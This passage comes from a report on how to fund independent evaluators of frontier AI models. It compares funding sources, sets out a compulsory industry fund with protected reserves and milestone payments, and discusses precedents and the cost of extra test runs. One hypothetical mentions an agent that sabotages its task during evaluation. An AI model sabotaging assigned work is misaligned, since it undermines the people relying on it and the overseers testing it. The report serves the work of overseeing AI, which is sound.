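Koivula and Tlaie proposed a fund that AI companies would join voluntarily. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million for a top company. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, would provide the initial money. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their resources. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, and rotate those who had worked with the same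 company for a set period.

A $50 million contribution from one company would cover the invented evaluator's $575,000 yearly computing bill about 87 times over. But because the formula is based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computers could pay far less into the fund than one that builds data centres, even if its models were just as risky. Charging by total spending on AI, including rent, would be fairer.

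| Payer | Size | Duration | Can the payer withdraw? | Who chooses the evaluator? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Up to tens of millions of dollars for a well-known group, much less for most | Often one to a few years | Not after making an irrevocable grant, but it can decline to renew | The donor |
| Government | Potentially the largest, but modest so far | The length of a contract or budget | Yes, when budgets or ministers change | The government |
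| Developer under test | Enough for almost any evaluation | Usually one evaluation or contract | Yes, often by not hiring the evaluator again | The developer |
| Voluntary industry fund | $10 million to $50 million from each large company, as proposed | As long as companies keep paying | Yes, by leaving the fund | The fund |
| Compulsory industry fund | Whatever fee the law sets | Until lawmakers change it | Not legally | The fund |

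A philanthropic grant is the best existing option for an evaluator that can get one. But a compulsory fund could support a whole profession, which grants can't easily do, particularly once audits become compulsory and every large developer needs an audit each year.

### How a compulsory fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues describe such a fund. A law would require developers to pay in advance, and the fund could take legal action against those that didn't. Fees would be set on a sliding scale by company size and would also depend on the expected amount of work, including how many model families a developer has and how much it changes them. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and the fund would publish an independent audit of its accounts every year.

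One organisation would decide which evaluators are qualified. A fund administrator, housed within that organisation but governed separately, would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it.

For each job, qualified evaluators would submit plans for what to test and how. An allocation committee would reject plans that weren't technically adequate or secure, then compare the costs of the rest. It could rotate work between suitable evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. Companies that sell infrastructure could give technical advice but not vote, which would keep a cloud supplier with a stake in a developer out of the decision.

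The administrator would pay evaluators as they reached agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection, and would pay the same whatever they found. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out paying more for each failure discovered, because that would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate.

The fund would have five accounts:

1. Core verification pays for the planned evaluations.
2. A protected reserve pays for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting a model after the developer has fixed a problem. Neither the developers who fund it nor the original evaluator could veto this work.
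3. Shared methods and new entrants covers training, reusable tools and better access to information, through open grants with a time limit.
4. Public reporting pays for compiling and publishing findings from many evaluations together.
5. Administration and oversight covers security, appeals, audits and the assignment of work.

The first two accounts would pay for most of the computing. The third could pay to adapt audit tools to a second cloud, work that benefits every evaluator but that none has much reason to fund alone.

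Lawmakers would have to create this fund, but in the United States the White House has taken a voluntary approach. NPR reports that the document AI executives signed there in September 2026 contains promises to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but no regulation for now.

### What the precedents can show

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing institutions, each of which supports only part of their design.

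The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a non-profit that oversees the auditors of public companies. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, public companies have had to pay fees to fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. This is good evidence that a non-profit can collect compulsory fees from a whole industry, but not that a fund can assign evaluators well, because companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

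Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines since 1992. They can't choose a more lenient US agency, and the agency can refuse approval after taking the fee. But the companies still run the clinical trials, and the fees fund a review of the results. An AI fund would have to pay for new tests, whose computing costs are harder to predict than a reviewer's time. The fund also wouldn't have the agency's power to keep a product off the market, since Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to provide evidence and leave the decision to others.

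Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about what people may post. Meta initially put $130 million over six years into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before any of them ends. This shows that a company can pay critics without being able to take the money back after a decision it dislikes. But the board relies on Meta to top up the trust, so the company keeps some power over the board's future. The board also has only one funder and reviews decisions about posts, so it has never had to divide a computing budget between competing tests.

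A developer could set up a similar trust without waiting for a law. To give evaluators much protection, the developer would need to provide several years of funding up front and let the trustees choose the evaluators.

### Cash, vouchers or machines

Kalkar and colleagues don't say in what form the fund should pay for computing. Cash is the simplest form, because an evaluator can spend it with any supplier and can use some of it for staff if the tests need more transcript reading and fewer runs. But an evaluator with a fixed fee keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it has a reason to stop testing early. The fund could reduce that incentive by giving the evaluator a separate computing budget and taking back what is left.

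With a voucher, the fund promises to pay for computing up to a set limit at any of several approved suppliers. CloudBank's awards to American academics work much the same way. An evaluator can't use a voucher for salaries, but it can switch to another approved supplier if its current one raises prices or closes its account. The fund should approve some of the smaller GPU clouds as well as the three largest, or the vouchers will strengthen the companies evaluators already depend on.

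The fund also has to decide who bears changes in price. A voucher for $100,000 buys 40,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, but only 33,333 if the price rises to $3. A voucher for 40,000 GPU-hours would protect the evaluator from that increase and cost the fund another $20,000. The fund can absorb the extra cost more easily than the evaluator can because it can spread it over many evaluations. A voucher for GPU-hours would need to specify the type of processor.

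Vouchers are less useful for closed models, where the evaluator has little choice of supplier. If the fund paid list price for tokens, part of the developer's fee would return to the developer as revenue. A developer that paid a $1 million fee and sold the evaluator $400,000 of tokens would have contributed only $600,000, before counting its cost of supplying them. The law could instead require developers to supply the tokens needed for the approved test plan free of charge. The developer couldn't then withdraw them over a bad result, as it could with ordinary credits.

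The fund could also reserve machines and lend them to evaluators. That would help when on-demand capacity runs out. But pooled buying saves little if evaluators all need the machines in the same weeks, and the fund would pay for the time they sit idle. Evaluators would also all have to use the cloud the fund had chosen. A small block of reserved machines for incidents seems worth having, with vouchers for most other rented computing and cash for evaluators with a good record.

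### When a test needs more runs

An evaluator can't always know in advance how many runs it will need. Suppose its approved plan is to run 100 tasks five times each, which costs $920 at the agent leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run. In one run, the agent sabotages its task. To find out whether this happens once in a hundred attempts or once in a thousand, the evaluator might want 3,000 more runs of that task. These runs would be the most important part of the test, and they would cost about $5,500, six times as much as the original plan.

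If the evaluator has to pay for those runs, it has a reason to report one odd result and stop. If the developer can refuse to pay, it can prevent the follow-up. If the fund always pays, evaluators have no reason to plan carefully. It makes more sense to divide the cost by cause:

- The evaluator pays for its own mistakes, such as a faulty harness, perhaps up to a limit so that one error doesn't bankrupt a small group. Kalkar and colleagues already propose that evaluators pay for the extra testing when a quality review finds that their conclusions lack support.
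- The developer pays if it changes the model partway through or its service fails. The fund can advance the money and add it to the developer's next fee.
- The protected reserve pays if the results themselves call for more runs.

Someone has to decide whether the results justify more runs. Kalkar and colleagues want the reserve to release money in response to documented risks and evidence, but they don't want the fund administrator to see any findings, because seeing them could affect its impartiality. The organisation that qualifies evaluators sees full findings, so it could confirm that a result meets the conditions for more money without telling the administrator what the result was.

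A shared reserve can be much smaller than the reserves evaluators would need separately. Suppose, hypothetically, that the fund pays for 40 evaluations a year, each with a planned computing cost of $100,000 and a one-in-five chance of costing twice that. To cover this risk separately, the evaluators would have to set aside another $100,000 for each evaluation, or $4 million in total. If overruns are independent, a shared reserve of $1.3 million would cover them in about 98% of years. A sensible fund would keep somewhat more, because a bug in a harness that everyone uses could make many tests overrun at once.

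### Objections to the fund

A fee that a large developer would barely notice could bankrupt a small one. A $500,000 evaluation is 0.1% of revenue for a company that just meets Illinois's $500 million threshold, but 10% for a company with $5 million. Limiting compulsory evaluation to large developers and risky uses avoids most of this problem. Kalkar and colleagues favour judging by risk, but they also want companies that merely use AI to contribute eventually, so the sliding scale would matter more as the fund grew. The drawback of a steep scale is that the fund would get most of its money from a few very large companies, which could delay payment by challenging their fees in court.

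Politicians could capture the fund by appointing a friendly administrator, refusing to approve the budget, or removing critical evaluators from the qualified list. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body in charge needn't be part of government, and that it may be wise to protect it from political shifts and government salary caps. They admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to detect than financial ones and leave the problem to further research. A fixed term for the administrator and a reserve covering at least a year of work would help, but the legislature could still abolish the fund.

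Evaluators could also become as dependent on the fund as they are on developers now. If the fund were the only payer, an evaluator that fell out with the fund's administrator could lose all its income. Published rules for assignments and a right of appeal would reduce this risk. Continued philanthropic funding would also help, since a foundation can support tests that the committee didn't think worth commissioning. The fund should let its evaluators take such grants if they disclose them.

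Slow payment is the most practical problem. An evaluator has 10 to 14 days with a model, and a committee could easily spend that long comparing bids. Payment by milestone makes this worse for anyone who has to buy computing first. The hypothetical evaluator would owe about $361,000 up front for its heaviest week, and a small non-profit couldn't wait for the fund to reimburse that much.

The fund could settle most of this before any model arrives by keeping a rota of qualified evaluators for urgent work and giving each of them a voucher they can spend immediately, up to a set amount. The committee would check the spending afterwards and recover any misused money. Kalkar and colleagues already call for developers to pay in advance, so the fund should have the money when the test begins.
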